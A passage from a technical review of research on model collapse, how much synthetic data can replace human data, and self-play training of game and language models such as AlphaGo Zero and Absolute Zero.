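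Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the π²/6 bound for linear regression. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extended it to a large family of standard statistical models. The bound holds only when the original data stay in the pool, the batches have equal size and weight, the samples are large, and the model has the right general form. If the batches differ in size, the constant changes. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) proved that, for Gaussian data, the squared error of the estimated mean never exceeds twice its initial value, whatever the batch sizes.

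Although the error is bounded, unfiltered output only adds noise in this model. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) points out that using only the first batch, which is real, would give an error of *v*, which is lower than 1.645*v*.

### How much real data is enough

Most of the newer work assumes that some fresh real data keeps arriving, mixed with model output that nobody can reliably pick out. Amin and colleagues call the synthetic share of each new batch α and give a formula for the error in the mean-estimation problem:

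$$\mathrm{Var}(e_t) = \left(\frac{t-1+\alpha}{t}\right)^2 \mathrm{Var}(e_{t-1}) + \frac{v}{t^2}$$

The table applies this formula, together with the sums above, to 100 rounds. An error of 1 is that of the first model.

| Training data | Error after 100 rounds | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| All real, everything kept | 0.01 | Falls towards zero |
| Half of each new batch real, everything kept | 0.06 | Falls almost as fast |
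| A tenth of each new batch real, everything kept | 0.78 | Falls very slowly |
| The first real batch alone | 1 | Stays the same |
| No new real data, everything kept | 1.63 | Levels off at 1.645 |
| Only the latest model's output, in growing amounts | 5.2 | Grows slowly without limit |
| Only the latest model's output, in equal amounts | 100 | Grows in proportion to the rounds |

Turgeman and Tirer found the exact dividing line for Gaussian data when developers keep everything. The fitted distribution approaches the true one if and only if

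$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}(1-\alpha_t)\,\frac{n_t}{N_{t+1}} = \infty$$

Here *n_t* is the size of the new batch, and *N_{t+1}* is the size of the whole pool after that batch is added. Each term is the fraction of the pool that is both new and real. Any fixed share of real data, however small, meets the condition. A shrinking share can also be enough. With equal batches, a share that falls like 1/ln *t* meets the condition, but one that falls like 1/√*t* shrinks too fast.

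As long as models write less than half of each new batch, the error falls at the same rate as with real data alone, apart from a constant factor. Above half, the error still falls, but much more slowly. Halving the squared error takes 32 times as much data when 90% of each batch is synthetic, and about a million billion times as much at 99%. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of crawlable web pages contain AI text, which would be below the halfway threshold. However, the result is for samples from a Gaussian, so it may not carry over to web pages.

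Knowing which data is real can help more than collecting extra data. In the table's third row, the pool contains about 11 batches' worth of real samples. Finding them and discarding the rest would reduce the error from 0.78 to 0.09. In Turgeman and Tirer's own calculations, with a million samples of which 90% to 95% were synthetic, perfectly separating real from synthetic samples increased the effective amount of data about a thousandfold.

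They also trained an image generator repeatedly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. When the training data included fresh real photographs, in any share they tried, the images stayed better than those of the first model. Without fresh photographs, the images never improved, but their quality didn't collapse. When the synthetic share was high, the improvement stopped after a while, which didn't fit the theory.

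### Results that require more

Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, are much less optimistic. They cite evidence that small, fixed proportions of real data are not enough. Their own theorem concerns a model that assigns a probability to each of a finite set of outcomes and has a temperature setting, which can make output more predictable or more random than what the model has learned. The theorem guarantees stability if the ratio of human to synthetic data exceeds a threshold, which rises steeply when some outcomes are rare. If the rarest outcome has a probability of one in a thousand and the temperature is neutral, the guarantee requires more than two million human items for every synthetic one.

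No developer could meet that condition, but it is sufficient, not necessary. In the same equations, with neutral temperature and no training error, any positive amount of human data eventually brings the model to the human distribution, which agrees with Turgeman and Tirer. The human share matters more when developers sample at a low temperature, because each round then favours outcomes that are already common, and human data has to counteract this as well as random error.

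Discarding old data also raises the share of fresh real data needed. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, trained image generators on pools of only 128 examples, which mixed fresh real data with the previous model's output, and added random noise to the synthetic examples. After six rounds on pictures of clothing and accessories, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their proper share. The noise had scattered the genuine bags and pushed other items into the bag category, so a developer who only counted bags would have missed the problem. Keeping the risk of losing more than half of the typical bags below 20% took more than 72 real examples out of 128. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*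 (2026), the image-type models remained stable throughout with 90% fresh data.

Accumulating data can also fail if a system discards an important variable early on. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, studied predictions from thousands of variables, such as the activity of 4,088 genes, where a first step discards most variables before the main model is fitted. If model-made labels cause this step to drop a gene that matters, no later training on the remaining genes can make up for it. Accumulating data avoids this only if the important variables still rank above the others when the labels are pooled. A fixed share of true labels helps preserve the ranking, but if the sample never grows, the system gets no better at detecting small differences.

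Amin and colleagues found a similar limit in classification, where a model learns to sort examples into two groups. Once more than half of the new labels come from earlier models, ordinary training, which picks whatever rule best fits all the labels so far, can stop improving even though true labels keep arriving. They also prove that, setting aside how much computation is needed, other algorithms can keep learning from the same mixture, so the obstacle in this case is the training method rather than a lack of human data.

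### Why the papers disagree about whether a model has collapsed

*Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) counts eight definitions of model collapse in the research, some of which conflict. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists several, including error that grows without limit, variety that shrinks to nothing, the loss of particular kinds of data, and a change in how much a model gains from more data.

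Whether a model has collapsed can depend on the definition of collapse, as the fifth row of the table shows. With no new real data and all earlier data kept, the error levels off at 1.645 times its starting value. This is not collapse by the definition Gerstgrasser and colleagues use in their proof, because the error is bounded. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) instead compares the model with one trained on the same amount of data, all of it real. After 100 rounds, the error would be about 160 times that of the model trained on real data, which is severe collapse by this standard. Both descriptions are correct. The first matters to a developer who fears that models will become useless, and the second to one who hoped that synthetic data would be as good as real data.

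*Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* presents a mathematical model of simple networks that learn from one another's output. The model predicts that the networks can settle on a structured dataset instead of degrading. That structure need not match the data the first network saw.

### Checking the output instead of adding real data

Developers usually filter a model's output before training on it, and the filter can bring in outside information. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a cycle in which a model generates examples, a verifier accepts or rejects each one, and the model retrains on those that pass. The verifier can be a person or a better model. Each decision provides at most one bit of information, but that information accumulates over many examples.

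In one test, researchers trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own output, filtered by a verifier. Its digits became sharp and looked similar to those of a model trained on all 60,000 images in the collection. Without the filter, they degenerated. This doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because the improvement came from information the verifier added from outside the loop.

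The verifier also limits how much the model can improve. For linear regression, Yi and colleagues prove that the model converges to the verifier's own estimate, including any errors in it. A stricter verifier changes how fast the model converges but not the result. If the verifier is biased, early gains level off and can reverse. A verifier that judges examples one at a time also can't detect whether the accepted ones have all become alike. Yi and colleagues describe related theoretical work in which repeatedly selecting the outputs that people prefer leads a model to produce only the highest-scoring kind.

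### Whether the outside source has to be human

According to the theorems, preventing collapse requires samples from whatever the model is supposed to learn, or a check by something that has information about it, but neither has to come from people. Marchi and colleagues use "human data" to mean data from any fixed external distribution. In the analysis by Wu and colleagues, where many models learn from each other, errors stay under control as long as every model gets information, directly or through other models, from a stable source, which can be an older model that has stopped training. In the TinyStories experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories used as "real" data. Those stories protected later models from collapse as well as any others could, because the task was to write stories like them.

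The data therefore has to come from people when the model is meant to learn something about people, such as how they write, what they believe or which of two answers they prefer. For other subjects, data from instruments or proof checkers would be enough.

Even when the target is human, stored text may be enough to prevent collapse. The π²/6 result requires one batch of real data that nobody deletes. A system could also keep its old parameters or retrain on the stored text alone, which in the table's simple problem works better than adding unfiltered output. Shumailov and colleagues expect companies that collected web text before language models became common to have an advantage. Collapse is a good reason to preserve such text and label it carefully.

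Stored text has two limits, however carefully it is kept. It contains a finite number of samples, so a model trained on it alone can't keep getting more accurate about rare kinds of people or opinions. It also stops at a date. Every theorem above assumes that the target stays fixed, but people coin words, change their minds and react to events. A model that preserved the text of 2022 perfectly would still be wrong about the people of 2040, so Shumailov and colleagues want developers to have new data from people as well as the old. How much new data a system would need depends on how fast people change. By Turgeman and Tirer's criterion, a small but steady sample can be enough for a fixed target, but nobody has worked out the equivalent for a moving one.

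## How much synthetic data replaces a piece of human data

A developer deciding whether to buy another human example or generate more synthetic ones needs to know the exchange rate, which is the number of synthetic examples that gives the same gain as one human example on a stated task. The theorems on collapse don't give this rate, because they concern how much real data keeps a model from getting worse. Measured rates run from about one to over a thousand, partly because tasks differ and partly because researchers set up the comparison in different ways.

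### The value of 200 human examples

*A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (Ashok and May, 2024) uses eight datasets. In four, a model decides whether a text supports a claim, and in the other four it answers questions about a text. GPT-3.5 wrote synthetic examples from the same texts, with a few human examples in its prompt to imitate. Ashok and May then trained Llama 3 8B on sets of a fixed size, increasing the synthetic share step by step.

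On almost all the datasets, replacing up to 90% of the human examples with synthetic ones lowered accuracy only slightly, but replacing the last 10% lowered it much more. Models trained on 5,000 examples did reliably better when 125 of those were human-written than when none were. Human examples could have an advantage because they share quirks with the human-written test questions, so Ashok and May also tested models on datasets the models had not been trained on. Accuracy still fell as the synthetic share rose. They could not determine what the human examples contributed. The synthetic examples were about as varied, though their questions were longer and closer to the wording of the source.

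To get an exchange rate, they trained models on purely synthetic sets of different sizes *x* and fitted a curve to the score *y*:

$$y = a_0 + a_1 \ln x$$

Then they added 200 human examples to a synthetic set and used the curve to find how large a purely synthetic set would have to be to get the same score. They repeated this for synthetic sets of several sizes, so the results have a mean and a median. The last column shows both divided by 200.

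| Dataset | Extra synthetic examples needed (mean) | Extra synthetic examples needed (median) | Exchange rate (mean; median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (claims) | 1,155 | 237 | 6; 1 |
| WANLI (claims) | 17,671 | 16,905 | 88; 85 |
| ROPES (questions) | 17,333 | 6,006 | 87; 30 |
| FairyTaleQA (questions) | 281,951 | 36,901 | 1,410; 185 |

The exchange rate is also the break-even price ratio. On WANLI, 200 human examples do the work of 17,671 synthetic ones, so they are the better buy as long as a human example costs less than about 88 times as much as a synthetic one. (Ashok and May's own sentence on this puts the ratio at 73 and appears to have the two prices the wrong way round.)

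Real price ratios fall on both sides of 88. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a project on labelling hate speech, 3,800 human labels cost $316 and the same number from GPT-5.2 cost $4.10, a ratio of 77. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), crowdworkers cost 41 pence an example. That is more than 200 times what a model on the researchers' own machines would cost (at most a quarter of a cent), but only about one and a half times what GPT-5.2 Pro would cost (about 36 cents). These prices are for labelling existing text, and writing a whole example takes a person longer.

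The largest rates in the table are partly due to the logarithmic curve, on which each equal gain in score requires multiplying the data by the same factor. Suppose that adding 200 human examples to 5,000 synthetic ones helps as much as making the synthetic set 4.5 times larger, which takes 17,500 extra examples. If the human examples had raised the score by twice as much, the synthetic set would have to grow by 4.5 × 4.5, or about 20 times. That would take about 96,000 extra examples, making the exchange rate about 5.5 times as high. Ashok and May advise against taking the FairyTaleQA figure literally. They read it as a sign that human data may allow a level of performance that synthetic data never reaches. On FEVER, by contrast, scores had already levelled off, and some of the estimates were negative.

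### Spending the same money on each

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, held the budget constant instead of the number of examples. They post-trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5) on two tasks: answering helpfully in conversation and summarizing Reddit posts. Each training example was a request with two answers, one marked as better. The models first learned to imitate the better answers, then to favour them over the worse ones.

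The researchers put the price of a human example at $1.30, based on what an earlier project paid its crowdworkers. A synthetic example cost 1.02 cents for helpfulness and 1.94 cents for summaries, so one human example cost as much as 127 synthetic helpfulness examples or 67 synthetic summary examples. A model with 8 billion parameters wrote the requests and the answers. A larger model then compared each pair of answers 32 times, and the majority vote decided which was better. About 99% of the cost of the synthetic data went on these comparisons rather than on writing the text.

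A trained model's win rate is the share of 2,048 test requests on which a third model rated its answer above a reference answer from human datasets. Most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars, and then it levelled off. More synthetic data even hurt Olmo, whose win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at $1,000. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that the small generator was the limit, because each further example from it adds less that is new.

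A thousand dollars bought only 769 human examples, which barely changed the models' helpfulness. At $13,000, or 10,000 examples, the best human dataset overtook the best synthetic result on helpfulness for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo. On summaries, human data stayed behind synthetic data for all three models. Qwen's win rate on summaries was 41% without training, fell to 20% with 230 human examples, and returned to 41% only with about 6,000.

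On the summarization task, the models had already plateaued by 10,000 synthetic examples, which cost less than $200, and they performed better than models trained on 10,000 human examples. It seems to have taken less than one synthetic example to replace each human example on this task.

The human datasets also varied in quality. One inferred preferences from Reddit scores, which reward jokes and early visibility as well as helpfulness. In all three model families, models trained on it performed worse than they had before this training. The dataset that did best on helpfulness came from annotators who compared chatbot answers using written guidelines.

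When 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget went to human data and the rest to synthetic data, the average result was worse than using the better source alone for nearly every model and task. On summaries, Llama's mixed runs had win rates of 52% to 56%, compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for synthetic data alone.

These results call for caution because models did the grading and a model had also picked the better answers in the synthetic training data. If these models favor qualities that people don't, the grades overstate the value of synthetic data. Two of the researchers checked 50 comparisons per task by hand. On helpfulness, they agreed with the grading model 72% and 76% of the time and with each other 80% of the time. On summaries, they agreed with each other only 60% of the time, so human judgment was an unreliable standard there.

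The other reason is that the generator was trained on human text, and its prompts included a human-written sample for length and format. The experiment therefore measures only what new human data adds to a large body of existing human text.

### A formula for rewritten text

In pretraining, the main cost is computation. The law proposed in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* predicts how much of the training text should consist of pages reworded by a model, for a given computing budget. It gives the loss *L* as a sum of four terms:

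$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E(R) + F(R,D,T)$$

The first two terms are the usual ones for the number of parameters *N* and the number of training tokens *D*. *R* is the share of those tokens that are rewrites, and *T* is the stock of natural text.

*E(R)* is the error that remains however large both become. It depends on how well the mixture matches the text that the model will be tested on:

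$$E(R) = E_0 - \lambda_n \log\big(1-(1-\rho_n)R\big) - \lambda_s \log\big(\rho_s+(1-\rho_s)R\big)$$

One way to read this is that some of what the test requires is easier to learn from natural text, with weight λ*n*, and some from rewrites, with weight λ*s*. The two ρ's measure how far each kind of text can replace the other. If neither could replace the other at all (both ρ's zero), this term would be smallest when *R* equals λ*s*/(λ*n* + λ*s*). If λ*n* were twice λ*s*, the best share of rewrites would be one third.

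*F* is a penalty for repetition:

$$F = P\,(1-R)^{s}\left(\frac{(1-R)D}{T}-1\right)_{+}$$

The fraction is the number of times training goes through the natural text. The plus sign means that negative values count as zero, so the penalty starts only when training has to repeat the text. Rewrites reduce the penalty because they replace repeats.

Rewriting also uses computation that could have gone into training. The total cost is

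$$C = 6ND + 4N_r D R$$

where *N_r* is the size of the rewriting model. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Rewriting takes two for reading a token and two for writing one. With a rewriter of 1.7 billion parameters and a 32% share of rewrites, this adds about 73% to the cost of training a model with 500 million parameters, but less than 2% for one with 22 billion. Rewriting becomes relatively cheap as the trained model grows, which helps explain why the best share rises with the budget.

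The researchers fitted the law to small runs, then trained a 22-billion-parameter model with 33 times as much computation. Its loss was within 1.1% of the prediction. On a test collection of 16 sources, mostly general web text, the best share of rewrites rose from under 10% at the smallest budget to 32% at the largest, where the fitted curve levels off. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) had found that a mixture with about 30% rephrased text worked best, but it did not count the computation used for rephrasing.

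For questions and answers, the best share of synthetic data levels off at 77%. For mathematics and code it reaches 100%, which means this model's rewrites were a better source of both than ordinary web pages. The natural text in the experiment was a collection of educational web pages, which contains little code. The rewriting model had trained on much better collections of code and mathematics, and it passed on some of what it had learned when it reworded a page. The experiment did not compare the rewrites with good mathematics and code written by people, so it does not show that human text is worthless for these subjects.

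A model can also surpass the one that rewrote its training text. The 22-billion-parameter model predicted 10 of the 16 test sources better than its rewriter did, with about a tenth of the rewriter's training computation. A model trained only on natural text beat the rewriter on 6. On average across all 16 sources, the rewriter was still slightly ahead. The rewriter's ability isn't a hard limit because the new model also learns from the natural text in the mixture, and at this scale it had the capacity to learn more from that text.

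### Stretching a fixed stock of human text

The same researchers ran a second set of experiments to simulate a developer who has run out of text. They limited themselves to 5 billion tokens of web pages and trained models of 550 million to 3 billion parameters. The rewriter for each model was no larger than the model itself and was trained on the same pages. It was also trained on just 1,000 documents reworded by a stronger model, to learn how to follow the instructions.

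Training on the natural pages alone began to hurt results after about three passes. Adding rewrites helped at every model size, and the best share of rewrites grew with the available computation, rising from 13% to 71% for the largest model. The rewrites could add almost no outside knowledge, so most of the gain must have come from learning the same pages more thoroughly. The effect varied with the task, and on questions and answers, natural text alone was still better at the two smallest amounts of computation.

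Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, trained models of 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of web text, using as much computation as was useful. They had Llama 3.1 8B rephrase every page up to 32 times. Adding the rephrased pages improved predictions of ordinary web text as much as having 1.48 times as much human text would have. Joining all the versions of a page into one very long document raised this figure to 1.64. A third method, which kept the original page and inserted explanations of how each part leads to the next, gave 1.80.

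Their figures for the average length of a rephrased page and an inserted explanation make it possible to work out rough exchange rates per token:

| Method, 32 versions per page | Synthetic tokens | Extra human tokens they replace | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rephrased pages | 3.7 billion | 96 million | 39 |
| Rephrased pages joined together | 3.7 billion | 128 million | 29 |
| Original page with explanations inserted | 2.2 billion | 160 million | 14 |

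These rates are averages. Separate rephrasing had nearly stopped helping by 32 versions, so replacing one more human page beyond that point would take far more than 39 rephrased pages, and perhaps no number would be enough.

*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* reaches a much lower rate, about 1.4 tokens of training for each fresh human token replaced. In that experiment, a model with 400 million parameters had 0.8 billion tokens of human text. Repeating the text was worth as much as a single pass over 6.6 billion fresh tokens. Rephrasing it and recasting it as exercises raised this to 34.1 billion, 5.2 times as much, after training on 48 billion tokens in all. Across the other settings, the advantage over repetition ranged from 3.4 to 8.6 times.

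Much of the gap between 1.4 and 39 probably comes from how the two experiments measured performance. Kim and colleagues measured how well a model predicts web text, including its odd phrasing and incidental detail. The other experiment used nine tests of common sense, reading and science, and pages rewritten as questions and answers are good practice for such tests. The generators also differed. The one with the lower rate was rewarded for choosing material that the model had not yet learned and for staying faithful to the source. Without the faithfulness reward, the advantage over repetition fell from 5.2 times to 2.1 times.

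The gains from adding synthetic data don't always level off within the range researchers have tried. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on synthetic documents and questions based on a fixed collection of reading material. The model's score rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the synthetic data, up to 700 million tokens.

### Why the exchange rates disagree

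Some of the disagreement comes from comparing human and synthetic data at different dataset sizes. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (Pecher, Cegin and colleagues, 2026) compared purely human and purely synthetic training sets of equal size in 11 languages, on tasks such as sorting texts by topic. Up to about 100 examples, the two did equally well. Beyond that, more human data kept improving the models, while the gains from synthetic data stalled. By 400 examples, the gap was as much as 10 percentage points in languages with few or moderate resources and 5 in English and German.

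The first human examples were the easiest to replace here, apparently the reverse of what Ashok and May found, but the two studies had different starting points. Ashok and May added their human examples to thousands of synthetic ones, which already covered what the generator could easily supply, so even a few human examples could contribute something else. Pecher and colleagues started with no examples, when almost any reasonable example helps. Both results are consistent with a model running out of new things to learn from synthetic data sooner than from human data.

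How soon that happens depends partly on the generator. Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Generating More Help?*, kept a set of about 2,000 mathematics or physics questions fixed and had a stronger model, the teacher, write up to 32 correct answers to each. A smaller model, the student, learned from these. With *r* answers per question, its score roughly followed

$$P(r) = P_\infty - A\,r^{-\alpha}$$

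The first few answers to a question cover the common kinds of reasoning, and later answers mostly repeat them, occasionally adding a rare one. The score therefore approaches a ceiling, *P*∞. It began to flatten within the range tested when the teacher was weaker, but with a stronger teacher it went higher and was still rising at the end of that range.

For the same total number of examples, new questions helped more than additional answers to old ones. In physics, using all the available questions worked best at every dataset size, and in mathematics it became the best option as the dataset grew. Having the teacher invent variations on the existing questions worked less well than collecting more answers to the originals.

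The kind of material matters too. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents, models that act in software environments such as websites and code repositories. They fitted

$$L(D_r, D_s) = f(D_r + \kappa D_s)$$

where *D_r* and *D_s* are the amounts of real and synthetic data and κ is the value of a synthetic unit relative to a real one. With equal amounts of both, κ was about 0.6 to 0.7 for environments, just over 0.5 for tasks, and 0.3 to 0.4 for recordings of agents at work. That makes 1.4 to 3 synthetic units for each real one.

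Too much synthetic data also did harm. Success fell 5% below the level for real data alone at about nine synthetic environments, three synthetic tasks, or 1.4 synthetic recordings for every real one. He and colleagues link this order to how firmly something outside the model checks the data. A synthetic environment is a program that has to run, but a recording sampled from the model has no such check and can reinforce the model's biases. "Real" here means that the material wasn't generated for training, so these ratios apply only loosely to human thought.

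Cost again changes the conclusion about helpfulness. Banerjee and colleagues found that synthetic data did better at every matched budget because the same money bought about 127 times as much of it. But with 10,000 examples of each kind, human data did at least as well for two of the three models. Expert annotators charge far more than crowdworkers, so the ratio would be larger still with them, though their examples might also be more useful.

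### One budget at two exchange rates

At the prices from the helpfulness experiment, $1.30 for a human example and 1.02 cents for a synthetic one, a developer with $1,000 could buy 769 human examples or about 98,000 synthetic ones. The table applies two of the median rates from Ashok and May, 30 for ROPES and 185 for FairyTaleQA.

| Exchange rate | 769 human examples are worth | The same money buys | Better purchase |
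|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 23,000 synthetic examples | 98,000 synthetic examples | Synthetic |
| 185 | 142,000 synthetic examples | 98,000 synthetic examples | Human |

Human data is the cheaper choice when one human example replaces more than 127 synthetic ones, because it costs 127 times as much as a synthetic example. The calculations in both rows are based on the assumption that every human example is worth the same. But Ashok and May measured the value of only 200 examples, and their result doesn't show that the next 200 would help as much.

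Suppose instead that the first 200 human examples are worth 185 synthetic ones each, and every later one is worth 30. Spending the full $1,000 on human examples then gives the equivalent of 54,000 synthetic examples, compared with 98,000 from spending it all on synthetic data. The best plan is to spend $260 on 200 human examples and the remaining $740 on synthetic data, which gives the equivalent of about 109,500, because only the first 200 human examples are worth more per dollar than synthetic ones.

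This is consistent with the finding that mixtures fail, because Banerjee and colleagues only tried mixtures with at least 9,500 human examples. They never tested adding a small human sample to a large synthetic set, which they name as a question for future work.

A high exchange rate for a small sample is weak evidence of a lasting need for people, because after collecting the 200 examples once, a developer can reuse them for the next model. Buying new human data makes sense only when a new task comes up or people change what they want from an old one, and only if the exchange rate is above the price ratio. If generation became ten times cheaper, the break-even rate in the example would rise from 127 to about 1,270, well above every median that Ashok and May found.

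Plateaus are better evidence, because if synthetic data levels off below what human data can reach, no quantity of it is enough and its price stops mattering. Training Llama and Qwen on 10,000 human examples made them more helpful than any amount of synthetic data that Banerjee and colleagues tried. However, that synthetic data came from one generator with 8 billion parameters. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, a better teacher model raised the plateau without any new questions from outside, so a developer whose results have leveled off may need a stronger model rather than more human data.

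## Learning from self-play and from checked results instead of human examples

A stronger teacher model can raise the limit on what a model learns from synthetic data, but the best available model has no stronger teacher. It can still improve without demonstrations by practising on tasks whose results a verifier can check. In the best-known case, a system learned to play Go with almost no human input.

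### Go without human games

In Go, two players place stones on a grid to surround territory. There are far too many possible games to search through, so AlphaGo, DeepMind's first strong Go program, began by imitating people. Silver, Huang and colleagues trained a network on about 30 million positions from strong players' online games, until it matched the human player's move 57% of the time (*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, 2016). The program then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

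Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*. For every position, a network gives a probability for each move, *p*, and a forecast of the winner, *v*. Before each move the program runs 1,600 simulations, mostly of lines that the network rates highly, and this search produces better move probabilities, π. The program plays the game to the end and records who won, *z*. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

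$$(z-v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

The first part shrinks as the forecasts improve, and the second shrinks as the network's first guess gets closer to the result of the search. The last part keeps the parameters small. In effect, the network learns to imitate what it would produce with more computation, and the improved network then makes the next search better.

AlphaGo Zero started from random moves. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games out of 100 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network, after 40 days and 29 million games, won 89 games out of 100 against AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier version, which had started from human games. The researchers also trained a network of the same design on human games alone. It predicted expert moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but this didn't make it the stronger player,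 and AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

Go has three properties that made this possible. Its rules are exact, so a program can work out the consequences of any move without a physical board. Counting territory at the end of a game determines the winner with certainty. Simulation is fast, and 4.9 million games took three days, or about 19 games a second. People supplied only the rules and the learning algorithm.

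### A language model that sets its own problems

Language has no rulebook, but computer code comes close to having one, because running a program shows exactly what it does. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used this to let a language model write its own exercises. One model takes two roles, the proposer and the solver, and the Python interpreter acts as the verifier:

1. The proposer looks at a few of its earlier exercises and writes a different one, consisting of a short program and an input.
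2. Python runs the program twice, rejects it if it fails or gives two different outputs, and otherwise records the output.
3. The solver has to supply a missing part. It predicts the output, finds an input that would produce a given output, or writes a program that fits some examples.
4. Python checks the answer, and training updates the model in both roles.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, applied a similar loop to mathematics problems in ordinary language, with one copy of a model writing the problems and another solving them. A code interpreter can't check the answers to such problems, so the solver answered each one several times and its most common answer counted as correct.

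Both systems reward the proposer for questions of the right difficulty, but they define it differently. If *s* is the solver's success rate on a question, the rewards are

$$r_{\text{Absolute Zero}} = 1 - s \quad (0 < s < 1), \qquad r_{\text{R-Zero}} = 1 - 2\left|s - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

Absolute Zero gives no reward for questions that the solver always or never gets right. R-Zero also subtracts a penalty, not shown in the table, for near-duplicate questions.

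| Successes in 8 attempts | Absolute Zero reward | R-Zero reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

R-Zero therefore favours questions that the solver gets right about half the time, while Absolute Zero favours those it gets right rarely but not never. Both avoid the extremes because training compares each attempt with the average of its group, so the model learns nothing from a question if all eight attempts earn the same mark. The variance of the marks is *s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the share of attempts that are correct, and it is largest when *s* is one half.

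R-Zero counts an attempt as successful if it agrees with the majority, so if five of eight attempts give the same wrong answer, training reinforces the mistake.

### What the models gained, and what they started with

Absolute Zero raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter coding model, Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, from 23.9 to 39.1 on six mathematics tests and from 56.6 to 61.6 on three coding tests. The trained model's combined score was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparison model. The comparison models had been trained on between 2,000 and 484,000 curated problems, and some of them scored higher in mathematics, averaging up to 45.8.

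According to the *R-Zero* project page, three rounds of training raised the mathematics average of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, from 42.6 to 49.1, and 5.5 of those 6.5 points came in the first round. A broader average that includes general reasoning rose from 27.1 to 34.6, although it was slightly higher after the second round than after the third.

*SQL-Zero* (Pedrozo, Dollis and colleagues, 2026) compared self-play with human examples more directly. Its models translate questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The database serves as the verifier by running the proposer's and solver's queries and comparing the results. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 38.7% before training. It scored 41.9% after training on 8,390 human-written examples, and between 43.7% and 45.3% after self-play on the same databases, depending on the round. The differences between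 self-play and training on the human examples were not statistically significant. Another model of the same size, trained on the human examples with a different method, reached 48.3%.

A gain of this size therefore didn't require new human examples. But "zero data" in these titles means zero *new* data, since every model here had already been pretrained on an enormous amount of human text. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, started from random parameters. Cowsik and colleagues also started self-play from random parameters, but their learners remained very bad at language.

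The gains also depended heavily on the starting model. Absolute Zero added 13.2 points to a 14-billion-parameter coding model, 5.7 to one with 3 billion, and only 3.2 to Llama 3.1 8B, which began with a much lower score. The 7-billion-parameter coding model was worse at mathematics than the ordinary version before self-play and slightly better afterwards, apparently because it already knew more about code. Self-play seems to build on abilities the model gained in pretraining. Some earlier research found that this kind of reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce occasionally.

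### When practice stops helping

AlphaGo Zero kept improving for weeks, but language models in these loops usually stop improving within a few rounds, and many then get worse. In the SQL experiments, nearly all the gain came in the first round. Later rounds lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score on databases unlike those it had practised on from 82.4% to 79.8%. In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for five rounds on an 8-billion-parameter model. Its final average score was 39.4, only slightly above the 38.9 it had scored without training.

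In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B for 15 rounds with each of six methods. Performance rose, levelled off and then declined with all six. In the case they examine most closely, accuracy on competition mathematics peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and had fallen to 28.9% by round 15. They call this run R-Zero in the main text, but identify it in the appendix as a plain loop without R-Zero's refinements. R-Zero itself peaked at 48.7% in round 9 and was still at 44.3% in round 15, so the refinements delayed the decline and made it much smaller.

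To explain the pattern, Wang and colleagues measure how much each round offers that the previous round did not, a quantity they call the learnable information gain. After every round they train a small language model on that round's questions and answers. This model then scores text by how surprising it is, using the average negative log-probability per token, ℓ. If *D_t* is the data from round *t*, the gain is

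$$C_t = \bar\ell(D_t) - \bar\ell(D_{t-1})$$

where the small model has learned only from round *t* − 1. A positive gain means that the new round contains patterns that the old one didn't.

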